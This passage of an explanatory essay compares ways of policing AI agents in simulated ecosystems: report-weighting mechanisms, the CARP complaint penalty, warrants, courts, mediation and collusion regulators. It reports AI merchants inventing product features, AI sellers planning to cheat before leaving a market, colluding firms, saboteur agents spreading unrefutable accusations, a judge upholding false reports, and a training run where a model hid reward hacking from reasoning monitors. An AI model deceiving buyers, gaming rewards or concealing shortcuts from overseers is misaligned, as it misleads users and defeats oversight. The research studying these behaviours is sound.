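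The EU's Digital Services Act now requires something comparable. In the text published by the Council of the EU, online platforms must give priority to notices from approved "trusted flaggers". After a warning, they must also temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. Before suspending a sender, a platform must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the total, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, the sender's intention. Considering the share protects honest reporters who submit many notices, which EscRepVote's running total does not do.

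### How the five mechanisms compared

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by the share of violators each removed (the true positive rate) and the share of compliant agents it removed (the false positive rate). They plotted the first rate against the second, round by round, and divided the area under the curve (AUC) by the area that random removals would give over the same range of false positive rates. They call the result the normalised AUC. A value of 1 is no better than chance, and a value below 1 means that the mechanism tends to remove the wrong agents.

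Normalised AUC measures how well a mechanism distinguishes violators from compliant agents, but not how many violators it catches. For example, a mechanism that steadily removed agents from both groups until 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents were gone would score 3. It would also score 3 if the final shares were 6% and 2%.

The table gives the averages over eight runs. The "hinted" agents had the aggressive prompt with the hint, and the "explicit" agents had it with the direct instruction to misuse reports.

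| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, aggressive | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hinted | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, explicit | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
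| Chatbots, aggressive | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hinted | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, explicit | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, aggressive | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hinted | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, explicit | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

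EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and missed second place in the other by 0.01. Backfire came first in five settings, compared with EscRepVote's four. All five had agents whose prompts encouraged false reports, and such agents are easy to identify because they file so many. But Backfire also had the worst result in the table, 0.72 with finetuned chatbots, where it did more to remove good agents than bad ones. The vague norms about helpfulness and accuracy may have contributed, since an honest agent and a small verifier can easily disagree about them.

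Backfire bans agents for breaking a norm and for filing a report that the verifier rejects. If bad agents file few false reports, most bans for rejected reports fall on honest agents that made a mistake or whose reports the verifier wrongly rejected. On social media with aggressive agents, Backfire removed about the same share of violators as EscRepVote but roughly twice the share of compliant agents. An organiser who knows that attackers will flood the system with reports might prefer Backfire, but EscRepVote, whose lowest value was 1.77, is safer when the attackers' behaviour is unknown.

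That is still not very good. If removals follow a straight line, the normalised AUC equals p/q. Under the smallest sanction that deters violations, an honest agent's expected loss is the gain from a violation divided by (p/q − 1). At a normalised AUC of 1.77, the honest agent expects to lose 1.3 times what a violator would gain. At 4.47, EscRepVote's best value, it expects to lose about 0.3 times that gain.

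Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Ye and Steinhardt tried several values of k in a separate test with four runs per setting. With k = 3, the value used in the table, EscRepVote scored 3.40 against finetuned agents on social media, compared with 2.76 in the table, and 3.13 against aggressive chatbots, compared with 3.93. In the separate test, k = 3 was best in six of nine settings and k = 1 was never best. This supports penalizing false reports more than valid ones are credited, but the best size of the penalty remains uncertain.

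Weighting reports was also meant to reduce the verifier's computing, since the verifier need not examine every accusation by a discredited agent. EscRepVote used up to 37% less of the verifier's computing than Checked in eight of the 12 settings. It used more in the other four, including 71% more when agents were explicitly instructed to abuse reports on social media.

### Doubts about the judge and the attackers

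Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, decided which agents had really broken a norm. It was stronger than the verifier and could read the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions. Ye and Steinhardt compared its decisions with those of a more capable AI judge, and the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents. The more capable judge usually agreed with the violations GPT-5-mini found, but GPT-5-mini missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violations the more capable judge found.

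As a result, some agents that count as innocent victims were probably guilty. The stronger judge found violations by 37% of the sampled fishery agents that GPT-5-mini had cleared. The figure was 28% for chatbots and 13% on social media. The stronger judge may be wrong too, and the comparison includes no human decisions.

The scoring also doesn't account for why an agent was banned. An agent counts as a violator if it broke any norm at any point in the run. If it posted a misleading advertisement in round 2 and a rival got it banned in round 9 by inventing an unrelated offense, the ban counts as a success, although a court would require evidence of the offense alleged.

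Half the agents were bad, which makes every mechanism look better than it would in a mostly honest population. If bad agents were rare, most removals would be mistaken, as with reports about vehicles. For example, if one agent in a hundred were bad and the mechanism were three times as likely to remove a bad agent as a good one, about 97% of removals would be mistaken. Real agents also don't divide neatly into good and bad, and a usually honest agent may file a false report when a rival threatens its business.

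The proofs about EscRepVote concern one agent that sends a constant share of false reports. A smarter agent could save its false reports for the end, when it no longer needs a good score. Language models seem capable of planning this. Every AI seller in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) planned to cheat shortly before leaving the market, although nobody had told it to.

The proofs also don't cover agents that work together. In simulations, *A Collusion-Resistant Automation Scheme for Social Moderation Systems* found that colluding users were likely to succeed against a moderation system that only counted accusations. The paper's own scheme looks for suspicious patterns in who accuses whom. RepVote and EscRepVote are less vulnerable to collusion than a simple count, because a group of accusers can only force a check, and the verifier still has to uphold the accusation. But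 colluding agents could earn credit by reporting expendable accomplices that break norms on purpose, then use that credit against a competitor.

All the mechanisms except Naive depend on the verifier, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test attacks on it. The verifier reads the reporter's written reason, so a dishonest reporter can try to mislead it with a persuasive fabrication or with text that it mistakes for instructions. Reliability scores would make this worse, because each false report that the verifier upheld would raise the attacker's score. The verifier itself could also be dishonest. In an experiment in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a cheating central judge upheld all 55 false reports it received, and each one led to a sanction against an innocent agent.

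## AI sellers whose claims the platform cannot check

An online marketplace often has less evidence than a verifier that can read the advertisement or chatbot answer reported to it. If an AI seller advertises a phone case as waterproof, the platform cannot tell from the listing whether this is true, and it never handles the case. It only learns how many buyers complain, and some buyers complain about products that were exactly as described. A 2026 study of CARP, a penalty on sellers' reputations, tested how much a platform can achieve with complaints alone.

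### Inventing features to win a sale

CARP's simulated markets used the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, which covered 793,678 products. Language models acted as merchants and wrote the listings. Each listing started with only some of the features in the product's catalogue entry, and the merchant could add more. An added feature counted as invented if the catalogue did not support it. A few of these features may have been true of the real product, since catalogues leave things out.

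AI merchants rarely invented features for products without close rivals. They did so far more often when several of them sold nearly the same thing, because they could then stand out only by adding claims. The designers tried six ways of asking for honesty, including a polite request, a strict ban and a checklist. When merchants were under pressure to win sales, 43% to 93% of the features they added were still invented, depending on the model and the wording, compared with 82% to 99% without any request for honesty.

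These figures probably exaggerate how readily the models would ignore a plain request for honesty, because other instructions in the prompt conflicted with that request. One version told merchants their only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness, and another told them to ignore generic disclaimers. A company might well give its software such orders, but a model given contradictory instructions has to disobey one of them.

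The request that worked best was a warning to merchants that buyers would complain about invented features and that the merchants' reputation would suffer. It reduced the invented share to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 81% for Gemma 3 and 72% for Llama 3.3. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

Training can have a similar effect to such prompts. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) compares a language model's sales pitches before and after it was trained to win sales. In one example, the original model did not mention what a case was made of. After one kind of training, it praised the case's "high-quality materials", and after another, it said the case was silicone, though the product description did not say so. The silicone claim is false or at least unfounded, but the vaguer praise would be hard to prove deceptive even if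 the platform knew everything about the case.

AI sellers can also win sales by inventing features. In CARP, AI buyers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with invented features added. The model that chose the dishonest listing least often still chose it 80% of the time when it contained one invented feature, and more often when it contained several. Two other models chose it at least 95% of the time. The buyers could not check any claims and were told to judge by features and price, so a longer list of features was bound to look better.

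### A penalty for unusually many complaints

CARP first needs a model of where complaints come from. Let f be the share of a seller's added features that are invented, and r its reputation, from 0 to 1. A seller with a better reputation reaches more buyers, which the model represents by an exposure b(r). The harm in a round is H = b(r)f, and the platform observes the complaint rate

D = dH + n(1 − H) + ε.

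Here d is the chance that a misled buyer complains, n is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains anyway, and ε is random variation. The platform sees D but not H, so it cannot tell which complaints are justified. It then reduces the seller's reputation by

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ), where τ = n(1 + m).

The constant c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The platform counts only complaints above the deadband τ, a complaint rate equal to the normal rate of mistaken complaints plus a safety margin m.

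The factor 1 + λr increases the penalty for sellers with better reputations. Buyers scrutinise a trusted seller less, so d falls as r rises, and the same lie leads to fewer complaints. The designers estimate λ at about 3.6, which makes the penalty 4.6 times as severe for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. Without this factor, the most trusted sellers would face only about a fifth of the deterrence. In the deterrence condition, the factor raises S where p is low.

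The penalty is lost sales, because fewer buyers see or choose a low-rated seller. Reputation recovers gradually by itself, so a seller that stops lying can regain its customers.

The table shows one round for three sellers, each with a reputation of 0.8 (four stars out of five) and full exposure. The 5% rate of mistaken complaints and the value of λ come from the simulations. The 60% complaint rate among misled buyers and the 25% margin, which puts the deadband at 6.25%, are assumptions. With these two assumptions, the formulas reproduce two of the three harm figures that the designers give for a perfectly careful liar.

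| | Honest seller | Frequent liar | Careful liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of added features invented | 0% | 40% | 2.3% |
| Complaints from misled buyers | 0% | 24% | 1.4% |
| Mistaken complaints | 5% | 3% | 4.9% |
| Total complaint rate | 5% | 27% | 6.25% |
| Complaints above the deadband | 0% | 20.75% | 0% |
| Loss of reputation | 0 | 0.81c | 0 |

The frequent liar's loss is 0.2075 × (1 + 3.6 × 0.8), or about 0.805. If c were 0.5, its reputation would fall from four stars to about two. The honest seller loses nothing, even though one buyer in 20 complained.

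The deadband works like the tolerance that lets a drone drift slightly off its declared path. It brings q close to zero for honest sellers, but a seller that lies only a little can go unpunished. The careful liar in the table invents about one in 44 of the features it adds and is not penalized.

The deadband protects small sellers less than large ones. An honest seller with 100 sales in a round averages five complaints, but in about 23% of rounds it will by chance get seven or more, which exceeds the deadband. With 1,000 sales, the chance of exceeding it drops to about 4%. A platform with many small sellers would therefore need to give them a wider margin or add up their complaints over several rounds.

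### What honest sellers lost

The designers compared CARP with other ways to turn complaints into a reputation. Each market had 30 merchants and ran for five rounds, and the designers repeated the comparison for 30 sets of merchants and products.

| Policy | What lowers a seller's reputation | Sales an honest seller keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Nothing | 100% |
| Flat penalty | Every complaint, equally for all sellers | 91% |
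| Weighted average (EWMA) | Complaints, with more weight on recent ones | 96% |
| Beta reputation | The share of dissatisfied buyers in the seller's whole history | 96% |
| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | Complaints that add up to more than a threshold | 96% |
| CARP without the deadband | Every complaint, more heavily for trusted sellers | 89% |
| CARP | Complaints above the deadband, more heavily for trusted sellers | 100% |

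Honest sellers in these markets lost sales only because of mistaken complaints. CARP without its deadband harmed them more than the flat penalty did, because its harsher penalties for trusted sellers increased the harm from each mistaken complaint. A platform that wants to be stricter with trusted sellers therefore needs the deadband more than other platforms do.

CARP also had the best overall result for all four models on a measure that combined the share of buyers misled with the damage to honest sellers. The cumulative sum did worse partly because it reacts only after enough complaints have built up. In all these comparisons, however, merchants received an extra note whenever their reputation fell. The designers' other experiments show that this note strongly affected what merchants wrote, so the result reflects the penalty and the note together.

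The designers also told merchants about the deadband, though not its exact level, and instructed them to stay just below it. The models did this badly. They invented 47% to 77% of added features and misled 24% to 35% of buyers, and their reputations collapsed. A perfectly calculating liar would have misled only about 2% of buyers, because misleading more would have triggered the penalty. A more capable model might therefore escape the penalty and still do less harm than these models did.

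### When complaints carry no information

A liar can avoid every penalty by inventing just enough to keep its complaint rate at the deadband. With full exposure, that share is

f* = mn/(d − n).

With the values in the table, f* is 2.3%. If mistaken complaints were four times as common, at 20%, the deadband would rise to 25% and f* to 12.5%. The liar could also invent more if misled buyers rarely complained. At d = 10%, it could invent a quarter of its added features, and at 6.25% it could invent all of them, because even a completely false listing would draw no more complaints than the platform forgives. The CARP paper reports the same limit, where true complaints become indistinguishable from noise, and concludes that the platform would then need a better complaint signal.

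The platform also has to know the normal rate of mistaken complaints. If it assumes 5% and the real rate is 8%, every honest seller will exceed the deadband in an average round, and the best-rated ones will lose most. The same would happen to a trusted seller if its rivals filed enough malicious complaints, but the simulations did not include such complaints. The paper leaves continuous adjustment of the deadband and collusion among merchants to future work.

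Buyers of some services have little reason to complain even when the seller has cheated them. A car owner whose mechanic replaces a good part still drives away with a working car, as an honest mechanic's customer would. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for credence goods with GPT-5.1 agents acting as four experts and four customers.

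Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and gets 10 if an expert solves it. Only the expert knows which it is. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. The expert can leave a big problem unsolved, give an expensive treatment to someone who needed the cheap one, or charge for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. Customers notice if their problem is unsolved, but a customer with a small problem who pays the higher price cannot tell whether the expert overcharged.

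Experts with no special instructions, or with instructions to pursue their own interest, kept defrauding customers through all 16 rounds. In some markets, customers could recognise an expert they had dealt with before, so each expert could build a reputation with each customer. This often reduced overcharging and unsolved problems slightly, but unnecessary treatment increased. Erlei and Meub found no consistent benefit to the market as a whole.

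The objectives given to the experts made much more difference. Experts rarely cheated when they were instructed to care about everyone's total gain or to dislike unequal outcomes, although those told to dislike inequality gave more unnecessary treatment. In single-round markets, a liability rule that forced experts to solve every problem brought all customers into the market, but experts could still overcharge. Enforcing such a rule in practice would require someone to establish that the expert had failed, which Erlei and Meub note is often impossible.

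A platform has better options if buyers can establish the truth after a purchase. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests a voluntary warrant, for which a seller deposits money that it will lose if its claim proves false. After receiving the product, a buyer can pay a fixed fee to challenge the claim. If the product is worse than advertised, the buyer receives the deposit minus the fee. The seller's profit on a unit is

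price − production cost − δ × deposit,

where δ is 1 if a challenge succeeds and 0 otherwise. The price depends on the advertised quality and the production cost on the real quality.

If a good product costs 6 to make and a poor one costs 2, a seller saves 4 by passing off a poor product as good. If half the deceived buyers challenge, any deposit above 8 makes the deception unprofitable on average. An honest seller can offer the same warrant and lose nothing, because the simulation's check is always right. AI sellers deceived buyers less with such warrants than when they risked only their reputation, and the market did better even when the sellers were under financial pressure. The warrant rewards buyers for producing evidence, whereas CARP relies on the complaints it receives.

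### Whether the penalty deterred the merchants

CARP can protect buyers without changing a merchant's behaviour, because a dishonest merchant with a low rating makes fewer sales. This is more like partly removing the merchant from the market than deterring it. To test whether merchants would also choose to lie less, the designers ran markets of 30 merchants for six rounds. The merchants knew that their sales depended on their reputation, but nobody told them that inventing features would lower it.

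Some merchants received a short note, called SPARC, in the round after their reputation fell. The note said that something they had changed in their last listing was hurting their reputation and sales, and that they should reverse the change. It did not identify the change or mention honesty. In the same rounds, other merchants received a placebo note of similar length that asked them to review the wording and organisation of their listings.

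| Group | Penalty from CARP | Note | Change in the invented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | Baseline |
| B | No | Placebo | At most 4 percentage points from A |
| C | Yes | Placebo | Almost none from B |
| D | Yes | SPARC with memory | 17 to 62 percentage points lower than B |

The penalty in group C reduced the merchants' sales but hardly changed what they wrote. In group D, the invented share fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, which had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

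The effect lasted only if the merchants also had a memory of the drop. When the note appeared only in the round after a drop, they stopped inventing features, recovered their reputation, and then started inventing features again. With memory, a version of the note stayed in the prompt from the first drop onwards. It said that reversing the change had restored their sales and that they would lose those sales again if they repeated it. Gemma then settled at 16% invented features and Llama at 20%.

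The placebo groups show that merchants did not become more honest merely because someone interrupted them and asked them to reconsider their work, and that the timing of the interruption made no difference by itself. Groups C and D both faced the penalty, so the difference between their results shows that the content of the SPARC note also mattered.

The software sent the SPARC note only after a real fall in reputation, so no group received the note without a penalty. A merchant might have obeyed the note even if its reputation had not fallen. The designers call the merchants' honesty self-interested because the note appealed to sales and did not mention honesty. That may be right, but the note also told merchants what had caused the fall and what to do about it. The experiment cannot show whether merchants were responding to lost sales or following that instruction.

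The merchants' written reasoning is also inconclusive. Under the penalty, merchants blamed a fall in reputation or sales on a claim they had added in 62% to 80% of their explanations, while merchants who could lie freely almost never gave this reason. However, the penalized merchants may just have been repeating the diagnosis in the note.

In another comparison, the designers explained to merchants in every round how invented features, complaints and sales were linked. Many merchants then mentioned the link in their reasoning, but about half of the features they added were still invented, compared with 6% to 31% for merchants with SPARC. The designers conclude that experiencing a loss changes merchants' conduct when an explanation does not. The difference could also arise because only merchants with SPARC were told to undo something.

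Deterrence means that an agent avoids a violation because it expects a later sanction. The merchants in group C were not a fair test of deterrence because they had only six rounds to discover what the penalty was for. Brafman and Tennenholtz's robot designers, by contrast, know about the punishers before they build anything. The earlier warning about complaints came closer to an announced sanction, and it reduced lying moderately in two models and little in the other two. SPARC is better described as a prompt triggered by a penalty than as deterrence.

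A platform can lower a seller's rating, but it normally cannot add to the instructions of a seller's AI agent. Only the agent's owner can do that, and a profit-seeking owner would have a reason to do so only if the penalty cost more than the lies earned.

### Penalising the signal instead of the conduct

A seller can reduce complaints by telling fewer lies, but it can also offer refunds to buyers who stay silent, or choose lies that buyers cannot detect. If a seller falsely claims that a case is waterproof and made of recycled plastic, a buyer will soon discover the first lie but probably not the second. CARP's simulations leave out the strategy of choosing undetectable lies, because the chance of a complaint depends on how much a seller invents and how trusted it is, but not on which features it invents. On a real platform, a penalty for complaints could push sellers towards claims that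 nobody can check.

Google observed a comparable substitution while training a single model, a very different setting from an ecosystem of competing agents. Models in training sometimes reward hack, meaning they find a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model can respond to such pressure by taking fewer shortcuts or only by writing about them less.

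Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from the report. The training run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

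If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 by the end of training for every 100 it took at the start. The number it took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the training by how often the model mentioned shortcuts would have seen an improvement, even though its conduct had become worse and harder to detect.

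In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, such language stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The written reasoning is useful evidence only while the model has no incentive to hide its shortcuts.

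## Simulated markets where agents must pay to punish or to monitor

When the ordinary members of an ecosystem have to pay for enforcement themselves, each is always tempted to let the others pay, which is called second-order free-riding. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight ways of running a market of AI traders, some of which charged agents for enforcing the rules.

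### Eighteen traders and three goods

The market has three goods, and each of the 18 agents can produce only one of them. A unit costs 1 to produce and is worth nothing to its producer but 3 to an agent that makes a different good. When two agents that make different goods swap one unit for another, each gains 2. There is no money, a fifth of all stock spoils between rounds, and each agent can trade only with seven to nine neighbours.

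An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or defect, which means taking the goods and delivering nothing. The defector still has its own unit, which it may trade with somebody else for another unit worth 3. All the agents run on the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, and are told that they owe one another nothing and should maximise only their own utility. They can exchange messages and have a record of how each partner has treated them.

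Each version of the market ran for 200 rounds, the first 50 with only the 18 traders. Ng and Shen then added agents programmed to defect on every trade: four in round 51, four in round 101 and eight in round 151. By the end, 16 of the 34 agents were programmed defectors.

Under costly sanctions, any agent could spend 1 to take 3 from another, the same ratio as in the Bonn experiment with students. The target did not learn which agent had punished it, but all the agents saw that a punishment had taken place.

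The court charged 1 to file a complaint, which a program checked against a public ledger of trades. A convicted defector paid 5, and the victim received 3. An agent whose complaint failed paid a further 2.

The regulator was a program that monitored every agent and acted without waiting for complaints. It penalized agents that defected in more than 40% of their trades over five rounds, or at least three times against the same partner. It also penalized agents that produced very little or completed fewer than two trades in five rounds. Penalties rose from a warning to fines of 2, 4 and 6, and then to a suspension of three rounds. An agent could therefore defect in a third of its trades without penalty if it spread the defections across partners, and an honest agent could be fined if no one was willing to trade with it.

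Mediation let two traders hand a swap to a neutral program for free. If both did so, the program exchanged the goods and neither side could defect. If only one did, the outcome depended on rules the agents had voted on at the start, such as one that cancelled the trade.

The table shows the average utility of the original 18 agents.

| Institution | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
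|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides ask it to | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Changing partners | Agents cut links to defectors and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Regulator | A program monitors and penalizes agents | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| None | Agents can only warn one another and avoid defectors | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays the victim 6 | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
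| Public reputation | A program publishes a score for every agent | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Court | A victim pays to complain and may win compensation | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Any agent can pay to punish another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A later run gives an idea of how much. When they replaced the programmed defectors in the mediated market with language-model agents given simple instructions to sabotage it, the total rose from 1556 to 1773. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs accidentally provided extra trading opportunities. This unexpected change of 217 is larger than mediation's lead over changing partners (204) and much larger than the regulator's lead over no institution (79). The court and costly sanctions trailed no institution by 357 and 524, gaps that are harder to attribute to chance.

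### Why good records did not save the court

The court's ledger reliably showed who had delivered and who had not, so a true complaint should nearly always have succeeded. A victim gained 2 after the fee if it won its case and lost 3 if it didn't, so complaining was worthwhile for any victim with more than a 60% chance of winning.

According to Ng and Shen, the fee and the risk of a fine still discouraged victims from filing complaints, and the court rarely dealt with defectors. Even a perfect ledger does not raise p, the chance of punishment, if nobody files a complaint. If a defector gains 3 by keeping a unit and trading it elsewhere, a penalty of 5 deters it only if the court punishes more than 60% of defections.

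Costly sanctions had a more basic problem, because the punisher received no compensation. Suppose a sanction costs the punisher 1 and prevents later losses of 6, spread evenly over the target's eight neighbours. Each neighbour gains 0.75, so the one that pays for the sanction ends up 0.25 worse off, although the eight together gain 5. Each would therefore prefer another to pay. Angry students often punish anyway, but Ng and Shen's agents had instructions to care only about their own utility. Ng and Shen blame free-riding for the poor result.

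These explanations account for why an institution might fail to help, but not why it would do harm, since an unused court should leave the market unchanged. Yet the markets with a court and with costly sanctions were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed defector had arrived.

Heavy use of the institutions could explain the shortfall, but that would contradict the claim that agents avoided them. Each unit spent on a sanction destroys 4 units in total, so the 18 agents would have had to spend about 12 units a round to lose as much as they did. A complaint costs the market 3 units whether it succeeds or fails, so the court's shortfall would have required about 13 complaints a round. Ng and Shen do not report the number of sanctions or complaints. The agents may also have traded less because they feared punishment, or made worse decisions because of the additional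 instructions.

### Why mediation did better

Mediation works by preventing defection, so it needs no punishment and no evidence about past conduct. It also avoids second-order free-riding, because it protects the agents that use it. Cutting a link to a defector, which came second, avoids this problem too, because the agent that cuts the link primarily protects itself and any benefit to others is a by-product.

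Traders handed 58% of their swaps to the mediator, and none of the remaining swaps ended in defection. This market completed a third fewer trades than the market without an institution (8,330 against 12,563), but the original agents earned about twice as much per trade.

The comparison with the court was not entirely fair. Mediation was free while the court charged a fee, so the results do not separate the benefit of preventing defection from the benefit of a free service. A mediator that charged each side 1 for a one-unit swap would take half the gain from trade. The instructions in the mediated market also described delegation as an agent's strongest tool against defection and recommended it when dealing with partners who had a bad history.

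A mediator can prevent defection only in acts it carries out itself. It can exchange two goods at the same moment, but it could not make CARP's merchants describe a phone case truthfully or stop an expert from recommending a needless repair.

### False claims that the ledger could not refute

In a second set of runs, Ng and Shen tried to break the mediated market with saboteurs that ran on the same language model as the traders. They rewrote the saboteurs' instructions six times, learning from each attempt. Generic lies did little damage because traders relied more on the ledger than on the messages.

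The most effective saboteurs cited a real trade and added an accusation about motives. For example, they might confirm that a partner had delivered as promised, then suggest it was saving its best prices for someone else. The ledger contained evidence of the trade but nothing that could refute the accusation. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367, and utility over the whole run fell by 13%, to 1,350. Some of this damage may have come from the 766 tempting offers the saboteurs also made to waste the traders' goods and attention.

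Ng and Shen conclude that saboteurs can weaken mediation but cannot make it fail. The mediated market's total of 1350 is still higher than the 1209 that agents earned with no institution, but the market with no institution faced only the cruder, programmed defectors. Ng and Shen's definition of robustness requires a comparison under the same attack, and they tested saboteurs only in the mediated market.

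### Language models in public goods games

Other experiments also suggest that language models do not reliably contribute to a shared good when contributing is voluntary. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied models in public goods games with an institution based on costly sanctions. According to Ng and Shen's summary, ordinary language models contributed between 69% and 94% of what they could. Reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which work through a problem before they answer, contributed only 27% to 63%. They often worked out that free-riding had the highest payoff and chose it.

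The same reasoning applies to paying for punishment, so a better reasoner may be more likely to leave it to others. o1 and o3 are old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may behave differently, but an organiser would still take a risk by relying on agents to punish at their own expense.

CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, tested repeated play, reputation, contracts and mediation as remedies for defection in four simpler games with six families of language models. According to Ng and Shen, every model defected when none of these remedies was in place, and contracts and mediation worked best.

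In Ng and Shen's market, the result held for mediation but not for contracts, which did slightly worse than no institution. Agents created 4,817 contracts and broke 708 of the 3,330 that reached the point of delivery. Many agents refused to sign or let the offer expire, since they could trade directly without risking a penalty. An honest trader gained little from a contract with an honest partner, but still had to propose it, wait for a signature and deliver.

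The market without an institution did not collapse either. Even when nearly half the agents were programmed defectors, the original agents earned 89% of what they had earned at the start. They met the same partners repeatedly and remembered how those partners had behaved, so they already had one of CoopEval's remedies.

### A regulator in a market with two firms

Ng and Shen's market uses a version of the regulator that *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested against collusion. That paper used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two AI firms each make the same two goods, and each can make one of them more cheaply than its rival. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they can learn to divide the market so that each is the only seller of one good.

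An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, which the study builds on, set the price of each good at

P = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the total amount produced. A unit costs 40 to make for the firm that is better at it and 50 for the other. The table shows what follows if both firms compete, if they divide the market perfectly, and if they produce roughly 80 and 5 units of each good, a pattern that Lin and colleagues often observed.

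| | Output of the cheaper producer | Output of its rival | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Perfect division | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Observed pattern | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

Each firm gains 356 a round when the firms divide the markets perfectly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state that a sanction deters collusion if its size, multiplied by the probability that the regulator finds enough evidence, is at least as large as this gain. If that probability is 50%, the sanction has to cost a firm about 711 for each round of collusion.

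Their condition leaves out q, the chance of punishing a firm that competes honestly. This matters here because the evidence is indirect. Firms with different costs specialise somewhat even when they compete, so a regulator that looks for specialisation could accuse innocent firms.

The experiment compared firms under three regimes: no rules against collusion, a written prohibition in their instructions, and a governance graph. The graph is a public document that lists each status a firm can have and what moves it from one to another. A firm could go from active to warned, fined and suspended, and could earn back active status. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the published quantities and prices. Another applied only the penalties listed in the graph and recorded every step in a log that it could add to but not change.

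Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each regime 90 times, with firms based on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in various pairings, and rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The governance graph reduced the average score from 3.1 to 1.8 and the share of severe cases from 50% to 5.6%. The written prohibition made no reliable difference, much as requests for honesty often failed to stop CARP's merchants from inventing features.

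An average of 1.8 is still close to moderate collusion. The rating measures how far firms specialise and how concentrated each market is, not what buyers pay. The observed pattern in the table would be rated severe, yet its price is lower than under competition and the firms earn slightly less. A lower rating therefore does not necessarily mean that buyers are better off.

The regulator also sent each firm a notice every round with its status, the penalties it faced and advice on how to recover. As with the SPARC notes to merchants, this makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the fines rather than the advice.

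### Paying agents to look for violations

In both markets, the regulator could get everything it needed from public data, and its work cost the agents nothing. If somebody has to examine each case, the organiser must either pay for it or give agents a reason to do it. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) showed how agents could pay one another.

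One example is a forum that forbids certain content, such as copyrighted images. An agent needs one token to submit a post. A randomly chosen volunteer checks the post before it appears and discards it if it breaks the rules. The volunteer earns tokens only for finding a violation. If a fraction b of posts break the rules, the reward is 1/b tokens. For example, if one post in five breaks the rules, the reward is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, enough to submit one post.

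Tokens are useful only for posting, so an agent volunteers to monitor when its supply falls below some threshold. An agent that never monitors will usually run out and be unable to post. Agents therefore monitor to pay for their own posts rather than as a favour to the group.

The number of tokens must stay constant. If the forum collected the fees and paid the rewards itself, a run of bad luck among the checkers would leave too few tokens, and agents couldn't post. With too many tokens, nobody would need to volunteer. In Alechina and colleagues' design, the posting agent therefore gives its token to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the reward. In simulations with twice as many tokens as agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the predicted one with as few as 1,000 agents.

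Checking is worthwhile only if violations do enough harm. Let a post be worth 1 to its author, α the effort of a check and C the harm from a violation. Without checks, the average post is worth 1 − bC to everyone together. With checks, it is worth 1 − b − α, because a share b of posts never appears and every post takes effort to examine. Monitoring pays when

C > (b + α)/b.

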